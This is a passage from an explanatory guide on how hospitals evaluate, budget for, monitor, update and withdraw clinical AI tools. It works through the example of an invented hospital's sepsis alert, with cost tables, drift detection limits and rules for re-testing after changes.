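Duke's fast-track form still includes local testing for FDA-cleared products, listing results from a test environment, calibration data and configuration details. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* adds that hospitals should keep their own record of the version in use, because they remain responsible for local authorisation even when the company sends the updates.

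Many hospitals skip these checks. In the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey, analysed in *Health Affairs* in 2025, 65% of US hospitals said they used predictive models, mostly from their electronic record supplier. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. The figures are self-reported and three years old, and a hospital may have answered yes after checking only some of its models. Fierce Healthcare's *AMA releases AI governance toolkit for health systems* says that relatively few organisations report developed governance, including for vetting vendors.

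Hospitals omit the bias test more often than any other, which is a particular concern in sepsis. Joyce and colleagues cite analyses in which models trained on skewed past data underestimated risk in patients who were not white, leading to fewer alerts and later treatment. A hospital would not notice this from overall sensitivity. Joyce and colleagues also warn that hospitals with little money and few AI specialists may fall further behind. Groups of small hospitals could share one testing team, though each would still have to test on its own data.

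### What the sepsis alert costs

The pilot measured a median of 20 minutes of staff time per alert. At that rate, 3,650 alerts a year would take about 1,220 hours, or roughly three-quarters of a full-time nurse. The true total may be higher, because a few very long responses would raise the average without changing the median. A manager budgeting from the company's brochure might assume about ten minutes per alert, which would give about 610 hours.

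Those hours would be spread across ten wards, each getting about one alert a day. No hospital would hire a nurse at three-quarters time to cover them, so the time would come out of other care. The hypothetical hospital's full budget has more items than the two in its earlier estimate.

| Yearly cost | How the hospital worked it out | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Software | As before | £100,000 |
| Nurses' responses | 3,650 alerts × 20 minutes at £30 an hour | £36,500 |
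| Doctors' reviews | 1,200 patients × 15 minutes at £60 an hour | £18,000 |
| Training | 500 nurses × 1 hour at £30 | £15,000 |
| Clinical owner | 200 hours at £60 | £12,000 |
| Technology owner | 400 hours at £45 | £18,000 |
| Total | | £199,500 |

In the trial, 8 more in every 100 patients with sepsis received antibiotics within three hours with the alert. For 1,000 patients a year, that is 80 more people treated in time, at about £2,500 each. The confidence interval of 5 to 11 points gives a range of £1,800 to £4,000. If the half-point fall in mortality is real, the alert prevents five deaths a year at about £40,000 each, but the trial results are also consistent with it preventing none. The alert would also probably contribute to serious harm in one patient each year, and about 115 wrongly flagged patients would receive antibiotics they didn't need.

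A hospital could reasonably accept or reject the alert on these numbers, depending partly on what else would achieve the same improvement. Suppose the hospital's record system already includes a simple rule-based alert like the one in the Saudi trial, and that it would achieve six of the eight points with the same staff time and no extra software charge. The AI model would then add only 20 patients a year for its £100,000, or £5,000 each. The AI model's trial compared it with no alert, so the hospitals don't know whether a simple alert would do this well. They should find out before they sign a long contract.

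Claims that a tool will save time need the same care. Yousef and colleagues describe a study in which three pathologists read 167 slides of lymph nodes, taking 129 seconds per slide without AI and 58 seconds with it. At those speeds, a laboratory that reads 100 such slides a day would save about two hours a day, but the study measured only reading time in controlled conditions. Checking the software's marks, following up false positives and dealing with faults could use up some of the saving, and nobody would know how much until pathologists used the software on their ordinary cases.

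After weighing the cost, the invented hospital's committee approves the alert for one year on all adult wards, provided that the hospital tests the rule-based alert silently on the same patients and the nurses' response rate stays at 60% or above.

### Spreading to a second site

Suppose a hospital outside the trial wants the alert. It also has 20,000 admissions, but only 2% of its patients have sepsis. With the same sensitivity and specificity, its nurses would answer 3,260 alerts a year, almost as many as at the first hospital. If the share of sepsis patients treated promptly rose by the same eight points, only 32 patients would benefit, or one for every 102 alerts, compared with one for every 46 at the first hospital. The new hospital might do better to run the alert only on the wards with the most sepsis.

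If the second hospital keeps the same workflow, it doesn't have to repeat the randomised trial, but it still has to build the data feed, run the model silently, set its own threshold and train its staff. It also needs its own clinical owner, because its nurses had no part in designing the alert and have no particular reason to trust it.

The law may also make it harder for a hospital to share a tool it has built. EU law allows a hospital to make a device for its own patients without a CE mark under certain conditions, including that it does not transfer the device to another legal entity. Great Britain similarly exempts devices that stay within the organisation that made them, and trials across several hospitals come under separate rules. If the second hospital belongs to a different organisation, the first may therefore need to obtain authorisation as a manufacturer would. It would also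 take on a manufacturer's work, including warning the other hospital about faults, sending it tested updates and providing support when the alert stops working at night.

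## Monitoring, updating and withdrawing the tool

The committee approved the sepsis alert for one year, but the alert could get worse in that time even if nobody changed the software. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists changes that can alter a model's behaviour, including new equipment or coding systems, different patients, and a disease becoming more or less common. The hospital needs a way to notice such changes, someone responsible for acting on them, and a way to switch the alert off.

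### Drift after launch

Andrew Wong and others, who published the 2021 validation of Epic's first sepsis model, also counted the model's alerts at 24 US hospitals. In the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, daily alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, so alerts per patient more than doubled. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because severe COVID-19 can cause sepsis, but nurses also had to respond to the false ones. The University of Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020.

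*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a model for diagnosing COVID-19 whose AUC was about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 within that period. Those figures alone don't show whether the model was drifting or its AUC was varying by chance. A hospital has to work out beforehand how much its own figures could vary by chance.

*Clinical AI Beyond Development* describes several causes of drift. In one study, false positives varied with the make of scanner, and in another, performance fell when laboratories changed their tests. One model's calibration got worse while it still ranked patients about as well as before, so a hospital that checked only the AUC would have missed the change. But a shift in the data does not always reduce performance. A model used to decide which patients need blood cultures performed steadily while conditions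 changed.

### What to watch, and who watches

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* divides monitoring into three areas. Technical monitoring covers the incoming data, the model's outputs, calibration, delays and software updates. Clinical monitoring covers false alarms, missed cases, harm, differences between groups of patients, and how often doctors override the software. Organisational monitoring covers staff training and use of the tool for unapproved purposes. The seller and the hospital should agree in their contract who does what. A seller may spot a fault that affects many customers, but usually only the hospital can find out what happened to a patient.

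The available evidence depends on how much the software does by itself. According to *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, when a person reviews each output, the hospital can learn from what that person accepts, edits or rejects. If the software acts before anyone reviews its output, the hospital has to audit a sample of the software's actions afterwards. Nurses review each sepsis alert, so their responses are part of the evidence. In four studies covered by *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, clinicians overrode between 12% and 38% of alerts. Override rates like these are of little use until someone checks which alerts were correct.

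*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) argues that hospitals can't rely on the treating clinician to catch the software's errors. In one example, a doctor sees what looks like a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan, but the software marks it as highly suspicious for cancer. Accepting the result may lead to unnecessary treatment, while overriding it requires extra documentation and may leave the doctor liable if the software was right. Drift is also hard for clinicians to notice, because a nurse who answers sepsis alerts never sees the patients for whom no alert appeared.

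Somebody therefore has to look at all the cases together. In a radiology example, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives this job to senior radiologists, the heads of each type of imaging, and safety staff. They review logs of the software's results and the clinicians' responses, and have the authority to restrict the tool, suspend it or order an update. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* warns that without such an arrangement, responsibility can spread across departments, and complaints from users may not reach anyone who can change the tool.

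*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, a blog post (Yesil, 2026), reports on a review of 12 deployment studies. Nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch. The post does not identify the review, so the finding is hard to check, and some hospitals may have had arrangements that their papers didn't mention. Evans (2026) found a similar gap in written guidance. None of the 32 frameworks and guidelines for decision support that Evans examined suggested involving health professionals in monitoring after launch.

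### How much monitoring takes place

According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, 58.1% of US hospitals in a national sample monitored their AI after launch in 2024, and most of those did not check continuously for drift.

Research on monitoring is thin too. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review (which maps the research on a subject without pooling the results), screened 628 records and included 18 studies. Only a few of these followed tools in live use, mainly in radiology departments in rich countries. Monitoring led to action more often where the hospital had already decided who would respond and how. The review found almost no trials of monitoring systems themselves, so it is unclear which methods prevent the most harm. It also left out hospitals' internal reports, which probably contain much of the practical experience.

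Much of the same team (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 earlier reviews in *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*. The reviews consistently recommend monitoring but do not agree on methods, on which results should trigger action, or on what the action should be. Their agreement that monitoring is necessary may be weaker evidence than it looks, because they draw partly on the same papers. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* found 39 sources, a third of them opinion papers or narrative reviews and another third simulations. Only one was a guideline, and it gave limited advice on measures and statistics. The invented hospital therefore has to set its own limits.

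### When a prevented case looks like a false alarm

A working alert changes the records from which the hospital calculates sensitivity, the measure that would seem simplest to monitor. If prompt antibiotics stop a patient from meeting the definition of sepsis, the alert counts as a false alarm.

The table shows a year in the invented hospital under three assumptions. In the second row, all 240 patients who would get earlier treatment under the original programme theory avoid sepsis. This assumption is far too optimistic, but it makes the problem easy to see.

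| Assumption | Patients with sepsis on record | Caught | Missed | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The alert prevents no cases | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| The alert prevents 240 cases | 760 | 560 | 200 | 74% |
| The alert gets worse | 1,000 | 740 | 260 | 74% |

Sensitivity falls to 74% both when the alert helps staff prevent many cases and when the alert deteriorates. Prevention affects only flagged patients, so the number of missed patients stays at 200, but it rises to 260 when the alert deteriorates. The hospital should therefore track missed cases per 5,000 admissions alongside sensitivity. A rise could also mean that staff have started to take the absence of an alert as reassurance.

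Retraining could make this problem dangerous. If the hospital retrained the model on the records in the second row, the model would learn that 240 patients it had helped save were never at risk. It would give similar patients lower scores, and nurses would stop getting alerts for them. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* describes a study in which monitoring that accounted for this feedback could avoid harmful retraining.

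The cleanest solution would be to withhold the alert from a random tenth of admissions, as in a permanent silent trial. That group would include about 100 patients with sepsis a year, enough to measure a sensitivity of 80% to within eight percentage points. But the hospital already knows that the alert speeds up treatment, so an ethics committee might well refuse. Doctors can instead review a random sample of records and judge whether each flagged patient had a serious infection when the alert fired. This is slower, and the doctors may disagree with one another.

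### Limits for the sepsis alert

The hospital has about 83 patients with sepsis a month. If the true sensitivity is 80%, the monthly figure has a standard error (its typical variation by chance) of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 83), or 4.4 percentage points. A common rule is to act when a result is at least three standard errors from the expected value, which rarely happens by chance. For a monthly figure, the lower limit is about 67%. A quarter's data, with 250 patients, has a standard error of 2.5 points, so the limit rises to about 72%.

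If sensitivity fell to 70%, the monthly check would detect the fall about one time in four, and the quarterly check about four times in five. Three monthly checks together would still be less likely to detect it than one quarterly check, because each month's limit has to allow for more chance variation. A limit of two standard errors would catch more real falls each month but also produce more false warnings, especially if the hospital applied it to a dozen measures at once.

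A running total, like the chart used for surgeons' learning curves, can detect a fall in sensitivity sooner. It adds 0.75 for each missed patient, subtracts 0.25 for each one caught, and never drops below zero. The total tends to rise once sensitivity is under 75%. If the hospital investigates when the total reaches 8, it would detect a fall to 70% after about two months on average and would get a false warning once every few years.

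The hospital writes its limits into one procedure before the rollout.

| Measure | How often | Limit | Who acts | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions scored on schedule | Daily | Under 95% | Technology owner | Repair the data feed; tell wards to screen by hand |
| Number of alerts (usually 70 a week) | Weekly | Under 45 or over 95 | Technology owner | Look for new equipment, a moved ward or an outbreak |
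| Alerts answered within half an hour | Monthly | Under 60% | Clinical owner | Talk to ward staff; tell the committee |
| Sensitivity and missed cases | Quarterly, plus the running total | Under 72%, or over 70 missed per 5,000 admissions | Clinical owner | Review the missed cases; repair or suspend |
| Predicted cases compared with actual cases | Quarterly | More than 20% apart | Technology owner | Check the inputs; recalibrate |
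| Sensitivity in subgroups | Yearly | Under 68% in a group with 100 cases | Clinical owner | Find the cause; restrict use if necessary |
| Serious harm probably linked to the alert | Every case | Two in a quarter | Clinical safety officer | Suspend until an independent doctor has reviewed both |

Some of these limits will be crossed by chance. If nurses really answer 62% of alerts promptly, as in the pilot, the monthly figure will fall below 60% about one month in four. The clinical owner should ask the wards what happened each time, but the committee should base any decision about approval on the quarterly figure. For small subgroups, even a year of data may be too little to detect a real decline. The figure for a group with 25 cases a year could fall from 80% to 60% without crossing a three-standard-error limit.

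In the third quarter, the hypothetical alert caught 175 of 250 patients with sepsis, or 70%. The monthly figures were 72%, 70% and 68%, all above the monthly limit. The running total passed 8 early in the third month, a few weeks before the quarterly check. The hospital still recorded 250 cases, but the alert missed 75 instead of the usual 50, so prevention does not explain the fall in the share caught.

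The clinical owner and the engineers review the 75 records and find that the laboratory had installed a new analyser, which gave slightly lower readings for one blood test. The engineers correct for this and replay the quarter's data, and sensitivity returns to 79%. They run the corrected feed silently beside the live alert for two weeks to check that it works. Meanwhile, the old alert stays on because it still finds seven patients in ten, and the clinical owner warns the wards that it is missing more patients than usual.

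### Which changes go back a stage

An update can invalidate earlier evidence, but repeating every study after every change would stop anyone from fixing faults. Saini and colleagues want hospitals to set rules in advance for stopping, recalibrating and retesting a tool, and for returning to an earlier version. The rules for the sepsis alert might look like this.

| Change | What the hospital repeats |
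|---|---|
| New wording on the screen | A quick check with a few nurses |
| New threshold | A test on past records, then a close watch on the number of alerts |
| New laboratory equipment or record system | A short silent run on live data |
| Retrained model or new inputs | Past records, then a full silent trial |
| New recipient, or software that orders tests itself | A pilot |
| Use on children's wards | The whole sequence, starting with the intended use |

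A new randomised trial makes sense if the change alters what staff do or how patients might benefit.

A hospital can misjudge a new version of the tool if it runs that version silently while nurses respond to the old version's alerts. When an old alert prevents a patient's sepsis, that patient counts as a false alarm for any version that flagged them, so a new version that missed such patients would appear more accurate. Doctors should therefore review the cases on which the two versions disagree before the hospital switches.

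### Planned changes in the United States

A company that makes a significant change to a medical device in the United States normally has to apply to the FDA again. A predetermined change control plan lets the company avoid this for changes it can describe in advance. Saini and colleagues explain that the company specifies the changes and how it will develop, test and introduce them, while the FDA keeps its oversight. The FDA's guidance asks for three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes as long as it follows the protocol.

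The maker of a sepsis model might, for example, obtain authorisation for a plan to retrain it each year on a hospital's own data, as long as sensitivity on a fixed set of test patients stays above a stated level. Extending the model to children would fall outside the plan and need a new application. An authorised update can still cause problems at a particular hospital, for instance if it doubles the alerts on a ward that is short of nurses. A buyer should ask for a copy of the plan, notice of each update and enough time to run the new version silently.

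### When the supplier changes a language model

Updates are hardest to notice when the tool depends on a language model that runs on the supplier's computers. The supplier can replace the model without changing anything clinicians see on screen. The results of the hospital's silent trial, pilot and comparative trial then come from a version it no longer uses. The new version may well be better on average, but it could still make mistakes that the old one did not, and staff would have no reason to look for them.

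Liu, Chen and Ko (2026), in *From principles to practice*, recommend that hospitals record the versions of both the model and its prompt (the instructions it receives). This log is useful only if the hospital also measured quality at the start. Liu, Chen and Ko describe a tool at their own hospital in Taiwan that has supported doctors on dialysis rounds since April 2024 without any prospective clinical validation. If an update made the tool worse, the hospital would have no prospective clinical results to compare it with.

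The usual measures can also miss harm caused by an update. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) points out that research on software that writes notes from consultations has focused on saving time and reducing burnout. One project followed 20 clinicians through 8,527 consultations without measuring whether the notes were accurate or complete. An update that made the software omit more drug allergies could still save just as much time. The paper describes an assistant built into the health record, whose developers continuously evaluate it by combining controlled experiments, scoring rules, clinicians' feedback and technical monitoring. It shows that a hospital can run such a system, but does not show that doing so makes patients safer.

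A smaller hospital can keep a fixed set of test cases, with answers agreed by its own clinicians, and run them every week and before any announced change. The set has to be fairly large. In the Kenyan newborn pilot, specialists judged 12 of 118 recommendations incorrect. If an update doubled that error rate, a review of another 118 would have only slightly more than a 50% chance of showing a statistically significant difference. Testing both versions on the same cases makes the comparison more sensitive, but the supplier must not have trained on those cases. The contract should let the hospital stay on a fixed version until testing is complete, although suppliers eventually retire old versions.

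### Withdrawing the tool

A hospital can pause a tool for a few hours, return to an earlier version or retire it permanently. Returning to an earlier version is not always safe. If the invented hospital went back to the version from before the laboratory correction, the tool would start missing cases again.

Deciding whether to retire a tool is easier if the criteria are set before launch, as Duke's review form requires. A tool should be retired if it breaches a limit again after a repair, if nobody is willing to take responsibility for it, or if something cheaper does nearly as well. The sepsis alert's future depends on the last criterion. The committee approved the alert on condition that the simple rule-based alert in the record system was tested silently, and after a year it compares the two. The results of this comparison are invented.

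| | AI alert | Rule-based alert |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis caught, of 1,000 | 773 | 740 |
| Alerts | 3,623 | 3,940 |
| Nurses' time at £30 an hour | £36,230 | £39,400 |
| Software charge | £100,000 | None |

The AI alert found 33 more patients than the rule and saved about £3,200 of nursing time. In the trial, about one extra patient received prompt antibiotics for every ten the alert caught, so finding 33 more might mean that three more people are treated promptly each year. The software charge is £100,000. The committee decides to retire the AI alert and use the rule.

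The hospital replaces the alert two wards at a time, in random order, to compare treatment times on wards that have switched with those that haven't. Over a single quarter, this comparison would detect only a large fall in prompt treatment, because each group would have about 125 patients with sepsis. Before the first switch, the technology owner checks whether any other system uses the AI score, such as a screen that helps managers allocate beds. The hospital keeps the model, its logs and a record of why it withdrew the tool, in case it later finds that a patient was harmed.
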